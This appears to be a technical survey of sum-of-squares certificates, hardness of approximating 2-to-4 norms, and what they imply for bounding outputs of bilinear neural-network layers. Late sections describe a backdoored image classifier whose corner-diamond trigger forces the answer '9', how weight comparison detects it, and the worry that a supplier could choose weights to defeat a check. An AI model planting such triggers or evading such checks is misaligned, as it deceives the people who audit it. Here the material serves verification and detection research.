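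Three signs x₁, x₂ and x₃ give a small example. (For signs, the third condition uses xᵢ² − 1 for each i.) Setting Ẽ[xᵢ] = 0 and Ẽ[xᵢxⱼ] = −½ for each pair gives a valid pseudo-expectation of degree 2, because Ẽ[(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + a₃x₃)²] is then half the sum of the squared differences (aᵢ − aⱼ)², which is never negative. The expression (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 is 1 when the two signs differ and 0 when they are equal, so the pseudo-expectation of the number of differing pairs is 3 × ¾ = 2.25. No distribution over signs can have this average, because at most two of the three pairs can differ.

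The example fails at degree 4. The polynomial g = 1 + x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ is 0 or 4 for every choice of signs, so g = g²/4 and therefore Ẽ[g] = Ẽ[g²]/4 ≥ 0. The number of differing pairs is (4 − g)/2, so its value under Ẽ is at most 2.

### Equations that only a high degree can refute

Harrow and colleagues start from a system of 3XOR equations that requires a far higher degree. Each equation fixes the product of three signs, such as x₂x₅x₉ = −1. Dima Grigoriev proved in 2001 that for every ε > 0 and every large enough s, there is a system of O(s/ε²) such equations in s variables where no assignment satisfies more than a fraction ½ + ε of the equations, but a pseudo-expectation of degree proportional to s satisfies all of them exactly.

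A fixed assignment satisfies each equation in a random system with probability ½. If the system has s variables and 3,500 equations per variable, the chance that any of the 2^s assignments satisfies more than 51% of the equations is negligible for large s.

We define the pseudo-expectation Ẽ by multiplying equations to derive new ones. For example, x₁x₂x₃ = 1 and x₃x₄x₅ = −1 give x₁x₂x₄x₅ = −1, since x₃² = 1. If we can derive the value of a product without using any product of more than k variables, we set Ẽ of that product to the derived value. We set Ẽ of every other product to 0. Because the system has no solution, some derivation ends in the contradiction 1 = −1. But the equations of a random system overlap so little that every such derivation contains a product of a constant fraction of the variables. If k is smaller than that number of variables, the definition is consistent.

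Ẽ[p²] is also nonnegative for every polynomial p of degree at most k/2. Two products of at most k/2 variables belong to the same group if the derivations fix the value of their product. Products in the same group then agree up to sign, and Ẽ is zero on the product of any two from different groups. So Ẽ[p²] is a sum of squares of real numbers, one for each group.

### From the equations to the norm

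The rest of the proof follows the reduction from 3-SAT, but we also have to track the pseudo-expectation. Suppose a reduction turns each solution x of one problem into a solution y of another, and every coordinate of y is a polynomial in x of degree at most r. We can then define the pseudo-expectation of a polynomial in y by substituting these polynomials for the coordinates of y and applying the old Ẽ. This gives a pseudo-expectation for the new problem whose degree is the old degree divided by r.

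The PCP theorem, which comes first in the original reduction, would make r too large. Its job is to ensure that many clauses fail, and Grigoriev's systems already have that property, so Harrow and colleagues use a direct translation instead. The equation x₁x₂x₃ = 1 becomes three clauses, each of which requires exactly two of its four signs to be plus:

(x₁, y₂, y₃, z), (x₂, y₁, y₃, z), (x₃, y₁, y₂, z).

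The y's are new variables for this equation, and all equations share z. We can assume z = 1, because flipping every sign does not affect the clauses. The four signs in a satisfied clause multiply to 1, so multiplying the three clauses together cancels the y's and leaves x₁x₂x₃z = 1. The clauses can therefore all hold only if the equation does. Conversely, if the equation holds, we can choose the y's to satisfy all three clauses. If all three x's are plus, we set the y's to minus. Otherwise exactly one x is plus, and we set each y equal to the x with the same index. Each y depends on only three signs, so it is a polynomial of degree at most 3 in the x's. For an equation with right-hand side −1, we replace z with −z in the clauses. We replace variables that occur too often with several copies and add equality conditions between them, which does not raise the degree further.

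The next step lowers the degree much further, from a constant times s to about √s. In the test on two long vectors, each vector is supposed to be a product of about √s copies of the sign vector, so every coordinate is a product of about √s signs. Turning the test into a sum of fourth powers uses the input u ⊗ v, whose coordinates are quadratic, and this lowers the degree by another constant factor. The resulting matrix has d = exp(√s · polylog s) inputs, so the degree in the theorem is log d up to factors of log log d.

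For this matrix, Ẽ[f] is 1, although the largest output is at most ¾. The proof of the ¾ bound can use any mathematics, since the bound only has to be true. Taking a fixed number of tensor copies then widens the gap to any chosen constant.

In quantum physics, the same programs test for entanglement, and the pseudo-expectation describes an entangled state that the test cannot distinguish from an unentangled one. Harrow and colleagues show that a finer approximation, within about 1/d of the maximum over product vectors of dimension d, requires a degree nearly proportional to d, and therefore exponential time.

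### What a constant degree could still achieve

Tensor powers also give a bound for factors that grow with d, as Hopkins and Tiegel observed in 2026. Suppose a matrix has m inputs, and every certificate of degree below about log m overestimates its norm by a factor of at least 2. Its ℓ-th tensor power has d = m^ℓ inputs, and its norm is the ℓ-th power of the original norm. Taking ℓ independent copies of Ẽ gives a pseudo-expectation of the same degree for the larger matrix, and the overestimate grows to at least 2^ℓ. If m = 2^p, then 2^ℓ = d^(1/p), and log m is proportional to p. So for every sufficiently large p, certifying the norm to within a factor of d^(1/p) requires degree at least p/poly(log p).

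For a fixed degree k, certificates therefore cannot achieve a factor smaller than about d^(1/k), up to log factors in the exponent. The best certificate known at any constant degree achieves d^(1/8). For a million inputs, d^(1/8) is about 5.6, while the lower bound at degree 100 is about 1.15, ignoring the log factors. The best factor at degree 100 could be anywhere between these two numbers.

Still, this corollary rules out some factors that the reduction from 3-SAT does not. For example, exp((log d)^0.9) grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of d, so no fixed sum-of-squares degree can achieve it.

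| Norm factor | Any polynomial-time algorithm, under ETH | Certificates of fixed degree, no assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | impossible | impossible |
| exp((log d)^0.4) | impossible | impossible |
| exp((log d)^0.9) | open | impossible |
| d^0.01 | open | open, but the degree must be about 100 or more, up to log factors |

### Random quartics

For general quartics, which may have negative output weights, much larger gaps are known at low degree. Let f be a quartic in d variables whose coefficients are independent random signs. At a fixed unit vector x, f(x) is a sum of independent terms whose squares add up to at most 1, so the probability that it exceeds t is at most exp(−t²/2). A list of exp(O(d)) points covers the sphere closely enough to control f everywhere, so with high probability the maximum is at most a constant times √d. Vijay Bhattiprolu, Venkatesan Guruswami and Euiwoong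 Lee proved that the best degree-4 sum-of-squares bound is about d. The output gap is therefore about √d, or 100 when d = 10,000, ignoring constants.

To construct a pseudo-expectation with such a large value, we can start with the averages over a uniformly random point of the sphere and shift the average of each product of four different inputs by a small constant times 1/d³, upwards if its coefficient in f is +1 and downwards if it is −1. Before the shifts, the matrix of fourth-order averages, acting on quadratic polynomials, has eigenvalues of at least about 2/d². The shifts form a random matrix with d² rows and eigenvalues of at most about d · (1/d³) = 1/d², so if the constant is small enough, all squares keep nonnegative values. Since f has about d⁴/24 such products and each shift adds a constant times 1/d³ to Ẽ[f], the shifts add a total proportional to d.

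Raising the degree improves the bound only slowly. According to Bhattiprolu and colleagues, degree-k certificates bound the maximum of a random quartic to within an output factor of √(d/k), up to log factors. They also cite a 2017 result by Hopkins and co-authors that the gap is still about √d divided by a fixed power of k when k is a small power of d. Some programs that take more than quasi-polynomial time are therefore still off by a power of d. For arbitrary quartics, the algorithm in the previous section has an output factor of O(d/k), so at constant degree the right exponent of d lies between ½ and 1.

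Adding a constant to f does not carry these gaps over to the 2-to-4 norm. If f + C(x₁² + … + x_d²)² is a sum of fourth powers, then it is also a sum of squares, which proves that −f is at most C on the sphere. Since −f has the same distribution as f, such a proof requires C to be at least a constant times d. The new quartic has a maximum of roughly C or more, and its degree-4 bound is at most C plus another constant times d, so the ratio of the bound to the maximum is at most a constant instead of growing like √d.

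Quartics without negative coefficients can also have a large gap. Bhattiprolu and colleagues built one from a random collection of groups of four variables. Its maximum is at most a power of log d, while the best degree-4 bound is at least about d^(1/6). This quartic is not a sum of fourth powers either, because each term is a product of four different variables.

### Where a constant degree is enough

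As noted in the first section, degree 4 is enough to prove the hypercontractive bound of 9^k for polynomials on the Boolean cube, the set of all sign patterns. The inductive proof in the section on small-set expansion used the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality in a form with square roots, which are not polynomials. Working with two polynomials f and g in the signs, of degrees a and b, avoids this. The claim becomes

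mean(f²g²) ≤ 3^(a+b) · mean(f²) · mean(g²),

and f = g gives the original bound.

Write f = f₀ + x₁f₁ and g = g₀ + x₁g₁, where x₁ occurs in none of the four parts. Averaging over x₁ turns mean(f²g²) into the mean of

f₀²g₀² + f₁²g₁² + f₀²g₁² + f₁²g₀² + 4f₀f₁g₀g₁.

The last term is at most 2f₀²g₁² + 2f₁²g₀², because the difference is 2(f₀g₁ − f₁g₀)². Each of the two mixed terms then has coefficient 3. Since f₁ and g₁ have degree one lower, the bound for fewer variables gives each mixed term a factor of ⅓, which cancels the 3. It gives f₁²g₁² a factor of 1/9. The total is therefore at most 3^(a+b) times the product of mean(f₀²) + mean(f₁²) and mean(g₀²) + mean(g₁²). Every step adds squares of quadratic expressions in the coefficients of f and g, so the result is a certificate of degree 4.

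This inequality was central to proofs that the Unique Games systems built from the noisy cube, and from a more compact variant called the short code, have no good assignment. Barak and colleagues showed that sum-of-squares proofs of constant degree can carry out the whole argument. These systems had been evidence that Unique Games is hard for some weaker hierarchies of programs, which need super-polynomial time on them, but the somewhat stronger sum-of-squares hierarchy solves them.

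When Harrow and colleagues wrote their paper, no one knew of instances of Unique Games or small-set expansion that require sum-of-squares certificates of growing degree. If the claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is correct and P ≠ NP, such instances of Unique Games must exist, because constant-degree certificates take polynomial time to find.

### Other algorithms, and the exponential time hypothesis

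Ghosh writes that hierarchies like sums of squares capture most known efficient algorithms, with some exceptions. A polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the norm within a constant factor would have to be such an exception. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for linear equations, is already an exception for the 3XOR systems used in the proof. It decides in polynomial time whether such a system has a solution, while sum-of-squares proofs need a degree proportional to s. Anyone who knows which equations a matrix came from can therefore tell whether its norm is large or small. The theorem shows that low-degree certificates fail on these matrices, not that every efficient algorithm does. However, Gaussian elimination breaks down when a small fraction of the equations cannot be satisfied. Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish 3XOR systems in which some assignment satisfies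 99% of the equations from those in which none satisfies more than 51%.

Harrow and colleagues also cover a wider class of semidefinite programs, using a method by James Lee, Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer. These programs maximize over any convex set that contains the separable states, subject to some technical conditions. They need at least d^(log d) variables, up to log log factors in the exponent, but this bound applies only when the error must be as small as 1/poly(d). For constant errors, the unconditional bound covers only sums of squares.

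The claimed refutations of ETH do not affect any of these lower bounds. Harrow and colleagues proved only that certain low-degree polynomial identities do not exist, and this would remain true even if P equalled NP. ETH already implied that low-degree certificates must fail on some matrices, and their proof constructs such matrices without assuming ETH.

The new 3-SAT algorithms would themselves be exceptions to the rule that sums of squares capture efficient methods. Each 3XOR equation becomes four 3-SAT clauses, so Grigoriev's systems give unsatisfiable formulas whose sum-of-squares refutations need degree proportional to s. Searching for a refutation of that degree takes 2^Ω(s) steps. For large s, the claimed algorithms are faster on the same formulas, taking 2^O(s/√log s) steps.

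## Matrices with provable bounds, and what follows for trained networks

The hard matrices in the earlier sections encode formulas, graphs or systems of equations. If a matrix instead has enough rows that are independent draws from a well-behaved probability distribution, degree-4 sum-of-squares certificates bound its 2-to-4 norm within a constant factor. Trained weights are not designed to encode hard problems, but they are not independent random draws either, because training makes the rows depend on each other.

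### Distributions with short certificates

Suppose that each row is an independent copy of a random vector a with mean zero. Averaged over many hidden units, the output f(x) approaches the mean of (a·x)⁴. The distribution is certifiably bounded if, for some constant K,

K(x₁² + … + x_d²)² − mean of (a·x)⁴

is a sum of squares. The output on the unit sphere is then at most K. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications*, list three classes of distributions for which earlier work had found such certificates.

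The first class contains distributions that look the same from every direction, such as the standard normal. For these distributions, the mean of (a·x)⁴ depends only on the length of x, so it equals a constant times (x₁² + … + x_d²)². The constant is 3 for the standard normal, so choosing K = 3 makes the difference zero.

In the second class, the entries of a are independent. If they have variance 1, the odd powers average to zero, and the mean of (a·x)⁴ is

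3(x₁² + … + x_d²)² + (κ₁ − 3)x₁⁴ + … + (κ_d − 3)x_d⁴,

where κᵢ is the mean fourth power of entry i. The sign matrix from the first section is the case in which every κᵢ is 1. If K is at least 3 and at least as large as every κᵢ, subtracting this expression from K(x₁² + … + x_d²)² leaves only terms in xᵢ⁴ and xᵢ²xⱼ² with nonnegative coefficients, and all of these are squares.

Distributions in the third class satisfy a Poincaré inequality: for some constant C, the variance of any smooth function of a is at most C times the mean squared length of the function's gradient. For the standard normal, C is 1. This inequality gives the certificate for fourth powers. The function a·v has gradient v, so its variance is at most C for every unit vector v. For a symmetric matrix B whose squared entries add up to 1, the function aᵀBa has gradient 2Ba, whose mean squared length is at most 4C, so the variance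 of aᵀBa is at most 4C². Therefore f(x) is the square of the mean of (a·x)², plus a remainder represented by a matrix with no eigenvalue above 4C². On the unit sphere, the first part is at most C² and the second is at most 4C². Both bounds have sum-of-squares proofs, so K = 5C² works.

Diakonikolas and colleagues give an example in which this method fails. The vector a is normal with the same variance in every direction, and that variance is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The squared length of a is then close to either 0.5d or 1.5d. If B is the identity matrix divided by √d, the variance of aᵀBa is about d/4, so C must be at least about √d/4, and the bound 5C² grows with d. But the distribution is rotationally symmetric, so it belongs to the first class, with K = 3.75.

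Barak and colleagues proved that degree-4 certificates give a constant bound for matrices with random entries, such as independent signs, if the number of rows n is at least about d² log d. With that many rows, the flattened matrix of the sample is at most slightly larger than the average one in every direction, so the certificate for the distribution also works for the finite sample after a small increase in K. When n is far smaller than d², no constant bound holds, because the input along a single row produces a mean fourth power of about d²/n.

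Matrices with few inputs also have constant-factor bounds on their norm, whatever their rows are. For d inputs, trying all 5^d unit vectors in the list from an earlier section bounds the norm within a factor of 2. The list has about 10 million vectors for 10 inputs and about 10¹⁴ for 20. A finer list of 21^d vectors reduces the factor to 1.11.

### Why every sub-Gaussian distribution has a certificate

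A distribution is sub-Gaussian if its projection onto every direction has tails that fall off at least as fast as those of a normal distribution. Equivalently, there is a constant s such that for every unit vector x and every m ≥ 1, the m-th root of the mean of |a·x|^m is at most s√m. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that every such distribution is certifiably bounded, with a K that depends only on s.

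By duality, it is enough to show that Ẽ[f(x)] is at most a constant times Ẽ[(x₁² + … + x_d²)²] for every pseudo-expectation Ẽ of degree 4. The proof draws many random rows and must bound, on average over the draw, the largest ratio of the first quantity to the second over all such Ẽ.

A theorem by Michel Talagrand bounds similar maxima. For any set of linear functions, the largest value on a random sub-Gaussian vector is, on average, at most a constant times the largest value on a normally distributed one. The theorem fails for quadratic functions, so it doesn't apply directly to f, which has degree four in the rows.

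Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid this problem with Hölder's inequality. For any numbers y₁, …, yₙ, the 4-norm of y is the largest value of

y₁w₁³ + … + yₙwₙ³

over all w with w₁⁴ + … + wₙ⁴ = 1. With yᵢ = aᵢ·x, this expression is linear in the rows. Hölder's inequality has a sum-of-squares proof, so the same rewriting works for pseudo-expectations that cover both x and w. The fourth root of the ratio thus becomes a maximum of linear functions of all the rows together. Talagrand's theorem then allows us to replace the rows with normal ones at the cost of a constant factor, and normal rows have a certificate.

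The proof shows that a certificate exists without constructing it. Many researchers had expected the opposite, because the small-set expansion hypothesis seemed to rule out such a certificate. *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* (Hopkins and Li, 2019) had shown that, under that hypothesis, no fixed number of well-behaved moments guarantees a certificate even for the fourth moment. The two results are compatible because a sub-Gaussian distribution has bounds on moments of every order. According to Diakonikolas and colleagues, bounds on moments up to order about d times a power of log d are enough.

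The theorem applies to the distribution behind the rows, and the rows of an actual network do not satisfy its condition with a small s. If a network has 4,096 inputs and a row of length 64, the unit input along that row gives one hidden unit a value of 64, so at least 1/n of the n hidden units have a value that large. A standard normal variable is that large with probability below e^(−2048), and no real network has enough units to make 1/n that small. A certificate for the distribution can still carry over to a random sample of rows, but by the count above this requires at least about d² rows, or 17 million for 4,096 inputs.

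### Estimating a mean from corrupted data

In robust mean estimation, an adversary replaces a fraction ε of the data points, and the task is to estimate the mean of the original distribution. The achievable error depends on how far a small group of genuine points can lie from the mean. If the q-th moment along every direction is at most 1, then by Hölder's inequality the average of any ε-fraction of the points is within ε^(−1/q) of the mean. Such a group therefore shifts the overall mean by at most ε · ε^(−1/q) = ε^(1−1/q). For ε = 1%, this bound is 0.1 with bounded second moments (q = 2) and about 0.03 with bounded fourth moments (q = 4).

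Without a time limit, an algorithm can achieve an error of this order by searching for a set of (1 − ε)n points whose fourth moments are small in every direction. The uncorrupted points form such a set. Any other such set shares most of its points with them, so its mean must be close to theirs. But checking a candidate set means bounding a 2-to-4 norm. Efficient versions therefore solve a semidefinite program that searches simultaneously for the set and for a sum-of-squares certificate that its fourth moments are small. A correct bound of another form is not enough for these algorithms.

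For data with bounded fourth moments, the certificates of Hopkins and Tiegel lose a factor of at most d^(1/8), and the error of the mean estimate grows by the same factor, from the best possible ε^(3/4) to ε^(3/4)d^(1/8). Earlier efficient algorithms had an error of √ε if they used only second moments, or ε^(3/4)√d if they treated each coordinate separately. The new error is smaller than both if ε is below d^(−1/2). Ignoring constants, with 10,000 dimensions and one corrupted point in 10,000, the new error is about 0.003. The earlier methods have errors of 0.01 and 0.1, and the best possible error is 0.001.

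The same certificates give an algorithm for robust linear regression whose error does not depend on how stretched the data are, which Hopkins and Tiegel believe is new for data with bounded moments. For separating a mixture of k groups, using fourth moments does not improve on the known requirement that the group means be about √k apart. Using eighth moments changes the required distance to d^(3/16)k^(1/4), which is smaller than √k when k exceeds d^(3/4).

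### How hard robust mean estimation is

Hopkins and Li investigated whether efficient algorithms can beat √ε with bounded moments alone. They showed that current methods, which rely on certifying moments, cannot do so unless the small-set expansion hypothesis is false or P = NP. The original reduction by Barak and colleagues leaves open whether certification becomes easy for data that look normal in many other respects. Hopkins and Li therefore added a step that averages rows, which brings the moments closer to those of a normal distribution. With this step, it remains hard to distinguish a data set with a very large fourth moment from one whose first 100 moments all look sub-Gaussian.

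An algorithm might still estimate the mean without certifying any moments, so Hopkins and Li study data that satisfy a related condition called resilience: removing any δ-fraction of the points moves the mean by at most a given distance. They prove that beating √δ for resilient data is hard, but under a stronger assumption than the usual hypothesis. In this version, the graph contains a single small set that few edges leave, and every set of the same size that does not overlap it expands well.

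The proof treats the rows of the graph's eigenvector matrix as data points. If few edges leave a set containing a fraction δ of the vertices, the average of the set's rows has length about 1/√δ, so the set shifts the overall mean by about √δ. An estimator with a much smaller error could detect the set. Hopkins and Li call their assumption nonstandard, though they know of no technique that could refute it. No one has yet proven that estimating the mean itself is hard for data with bounded fourth moments.

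### What researchers compute from the weights of bilinear layers

A bilinear layer generalizes the squaring layer. Each hidden unit multiplies two linear features, (w·x)(v·x), which gives a square when w = v, and an output matrix P mixes the results. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), language models with bilinear layers reached the same loss as models with a standard activation function when trained for the same time, and a marginally worse loss when trained on the same amount of data.

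Along any fixed output direction, a bilinear layer computes a quadratic form xᵀQx. Pearce and colleagues decomposed Q into eigenvectors and inspected those with the largest eigenvalues. In a classifier for handwritten digits, the top eigenvectors resembled strokes of the digits, and keeping only a handful per digit left the accuracy almost unchanged. In language models with up to 16 layers, they studied output features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe a model's internal activity using a few features at a time. For most features, predictions from two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's strength on inputs where it was active.

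For unit inputs, the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Q are also exact bounds on the output in that direction. The length of the whole output vector is harder to bound, because its square is a quartic. If w = v for every hidden unit and P leaves the hidden values unchanged, this quartic is the sum of fourth powers from the first section. So finding the largest output length of even one bilinear layer is at least as hard as computing the square of a 2-to-4 norm.

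One of the tools in the paper already yields an upper bound on the layer's output length for unit inputs. When no output direction is given, Pearce and colleagues arrange the weights in a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs, and compute its singular values to find important directions. The largest singular value is the upper bound. This is the flattening method applied to a bilinear layer, and a small change to the argument from the section on algorithms shows how far the bound can be from the true maximum length L. Write the top singular vector for the inputs as a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d, whose squares add up to 1. The layer's output on this matrix has length equal to the largest singular value. It is also a combination of the layer's outputs on d unit vectors with weights λ₁, …, λ_d, so its length is at most (|λ₁| + … + |λ_d|)L ≤ √d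 · L. For a layer with 512 inputs, the bound is at most 23 times too high, whatever the signs of the output weights. Pearce and colleagues do not report this bound for their models, and mention bounds on a layer's outputs only as something weight-based methods could plausibly prove.

### Stacked layers

Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, stack several bilinear layers. Three layers compute a polynomial of degree up to eight. They trained such a network on photographs of house numbers. It classified 85.4% of the digits correctly, compared with 87.3% for a conventional network of the same depth. Their method changes the coordinates between layers so that they can drop the least important dimensions. Removing about 70% of the dimensions did not reduce accuracy, and removing about 90% reduced it slightly. By a measure that weights dimensions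 by importance, the connections between layers had effective dimensions between 2.1 and 13.3, out of the 256 the network used.

Dooms and colleagues also prove an error bound for the whole network, written as one large table of coefficients with one copy of the input for each degree. If the dropped dimensions are small enough, the table changes by at most a chosen fraction η of its Frobenius norm. The paper does not take the next step, but by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the output then changes by at most η times the Frobenius norm times the eighth power of the input's length, counting the constant 1 that the network appends to its input. This holds for every input, but the Frobenius norm can be far larger than any output on the unit sphere. For the quartic 3(x₁² + … + x_d²)² with 256 inputs, the norm is 445, while the output on the unit sphere is always 3. Dooms and colleagues leave bounds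 on the classification loss to future work.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compare two networks by averaging over normally distributed inputs. For polynomial networks, they can compute this average exactly from the weights. In one test, they trained an image classifier to answer "9" whenever a small black diamond appeared in a corner. The trigger worked on 96% of images, and accuracy on clean images stayed normal. They measured how well each method separated the network before and after this training by taking the average similarity within the two stages minus the average similarity across them. The difference was 0.09 when comparing outputs on clean images, 0.24 when comparing weights, and 0.43 when comparing weights for the output "9" alone. The method also worked on a language model with two attention layers.

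Interpretability research that uses tensors is young, and the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) counts three substantive works. Another method, in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), describes a model's internal representations by quadratic features and reads their geometry from the weights. None of these studies computes a worst-case bound on a quartic for trained weights.

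### Hard matrices are legal weights

The matrices from the hardness proofs can be used as weights in a bilinear or squaring network. If the exponential time hypothesis holds, the theorem of Barak and colleagues therefore rules out a polynomial-time method that bounds the output of every such network within a constant factor. Even if that hypothesis is false, the same conclusion follows from the weaker assumption that Brunner and colleagues propose in its place. It also follows if small-set expansion is NP-hard and P ≠ NP.

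This rules out a general guarantee of that strength, but a method can still have a weaker guarantee or work for some networks. A company that wants to bound the output of one trained model only needs a method that works on that model. The general result matters more if someone might have chosen the weights to defeat the check, such as a supplier who hid a trigger in the model.

### Trained weights may be easier

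A network is easy to bound before training. Suppose it has d inputs and 4d hidden units, and its weights are independent standard normal numbers. The unit input along the longest row of the weight matrix gives a sum of fourth powers of at least about d². The spectral norm is about √(4d) + √d = 3√d, so Steinberg's bound, the squared length of the longest row times the squared spectral norm, is about 9d². The bound is therefore at most about 9 times the maximum, which is a factor of about 1.73 in the norm. It is good here because a single hidden unit can contribute a constant fraction of the bound.

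The bilinear studies suggest that training can concentrate the weights' effect in a few directions, which could make good bounds possible. Let A′ be the matrix that projects the input onto r main directions and then applies A, and let R = A − A′. The norm of A is at least the norm of A′, because projecting an input never lengthens it, and at most the norm of A′ plus the norm of R, by the triangle inequality. For small r, a list of points on the r-dimensional sphere is enough to bound the norm of A′, and Hopkins and Tiegel's algorithm can bound the norm of R.

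Suppose there are 4,096 inputs, A′ has norm 10 and R has norm 0.5. At this size the algorithm's factor is 2.83, so its upper bound on the norm of R is at most 1.4. If the search over the r directions is accurate, the total bound is 11.4, which is within 14% of the true norm. An algorithm with a large error factor can therefore give a close bound on the whole matrix's norm if it is applied only to a small remainder.

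The studies mostly measured accuracy on test data, so they don't show whether trained networks have such small remainders. A direction that hardly affects test accuracy may still allow a large output. Pearce and colleagues found an example in a digit classifier trained without added noise. Some of its eigenvectors were concentrated on pixels near the edge of the image that are active in fewer than 1% of the training images. By changing only these pixels, Pearce and colleagues could make the network misclassify digits.

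### Searching for bad inputs

The adversarial images are lower bounds on the worst case, and so are all results of gradient ascent. In simple cases, such a search works well. Take the quartic

f(x) = 16x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + … + x₁₀₀₀⁴,

whose maximum on the unit sphere is 16. With small steps, gradient ascent ends at the coordinate whose coefficient times xᵢ² is largest at the starting point. From a random start, this is the first coordinate in about 40% of cases, and otherwise the search stops at an output of 1. Twenty starts miss the maximum with a probability of about 0.004%.

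However, the results of these 20 searches alone do not prove that 16 is the maximum. In the hard matrices, the best input encodes an assignment that satisfies a formula, so a search that always found it quickly would solve 3-SAT quickly. If a search finds an output of 16 and a certificate gives an upper bound of 40, the maximum is known to within a factor of 2.5, even if neither method has a good guarantee for matrices in general.

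### What the theorems imply at real widths

The reduction from 3-SAT turns a formula with s variables into a matrix of size N = exp(√s · polylog s). If we ignore the logarithmic factors and use base 2, a layer of width 4,096 gives 2^√s = 4,096, so √s = 12 and s = 144. A matrix of this size would therefore encode a formula with at most about 144 variables, which current solvers usually decide quickly. This estimate does not appear in the paper by Barak and colleagues.

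A more careful count leaves even fewer variables. The network in the reduction has D² inputs, where D is the number of coordinates in each of the two long vectors. With 4,096 inputs, D is 64, just enough for two copies of a sign vector with eight coordinates. A formula with eight variables has only 256 assignments, and the count does not yet include the repetitions and tensor powers that widen the gap. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a matrix of this width is hard to bound, though it does not show that such matrices are easy to bound either.

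The amount of computation the known algorithms need is more informative at this size. With 4,096 inputs, the semidefinite program for a degree-4 certificate uses a matrix with 17 million rows, which is far too large for standard solvers. The faster algorithm by Hopkins and Tiegel takes about n²d² + nd³ operations for n hidden units and d inputs. With 16,384 hidden units, this is about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations, or roughly a minute on a processor that performs 10¹⁴ per second, ignoring constant factors. Ordinary hardware can therefore compute an upper bound for a trained squaring layer that is at most 2.83 times too high in the norm.

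### Signs, biases and normalization

This algorithm covers sums of fourth powers, whereas real bilinear layers have two different features per hidden unit and output weights of both signs. It can still give an upper bound on the length of their output. Let W and V be the matrices of the two features, and P the matrix of output weights. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the length of the hidden vector is at most the 4-norm of Wx times the 4-norm of Vx. For a unit input x, the output's length is therefore at most the product of the 2-to-4 norms of W and V and the spectral norm of P.

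This product can be far too high because the best inputs for W and V may differ, and positive and negative terms may cancel in P. In the extreme case, two identical hidden units with output weights 1 and −1 contribute nothing to the output but raise the bound. When signs matter this much, the weaker guarantees for general quartics are the relevant ones. Low-degree certificates can then be off by about √d in the output, as random quartics show.

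Pearce and colleagues handle biases by appending a constant 1 to the input, so that each bias becomes one more weight. But a bound over the whole sphere then also covers vectors in which that entry is not 1, which can make the bound too high. For example, a hidden unit that computes (x + 10)⁴ for inputs between −1 and 1 has a maximum of 11⁴ = 14,641. The extended weight vector (10, 1) has a squared length of 101 and the extended input has a squared length of at most 2, so the bound is (101 × 2)² = 40,804. Appending √10 instead of 1, and dividing the bias by √10, lowers the bound to the true maximum of 14,641. With many hidden units, no single rescaling suits all of them. Allowing biases does not make the general problem easier, since they may all be zero.

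The effect of normalization depends on where it happens. Many transformers rescale every input to a fixed length before a layer, so the sphere is the natural set of inputs for that layer. The inputs that can occur may cover only a small part of the sphere, so an upper bound over the whole sphere is valid but may be loose. If the network instead divides the hidden values aᵢ·x by their root mean square before raising them to the fourth power, the largest output is the hypercontractive version of the norm, which is also hard to approximate in general. Dooms and colleagues divide by a single average from training, which they fold into the weights. Their network remains a polynomial, but its inputs have no fixed length, so any worst-case bound needs a separate limit on that length.

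### Averages can hide a large maximum

Averages over normally distributed inputs are easy to compute even when the maximum is hard. For a sum of fourth powers, the average is three times the sum of the fourth powers of the row lengths. The comparison method of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues uses such averages. Its similarity score is 1 only if one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input. If the score is slightly below 1, the outputs can still differ greatly on rare inputs.

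Suppose a network with 1,000 inputs computes 3(x₁² + … + x₁₀₀₀²)². Adding one hidden unit that contributes 297x₁⁴ raises the largest output on the unit sphere from 3 to 300. At a typical point on the sphere, x₁² is about 1/1,000, so the new unit adds about 0.0003. The similarity of the networks with and without this unit, averaged over normally distributed inputs, is about 0.9999995.
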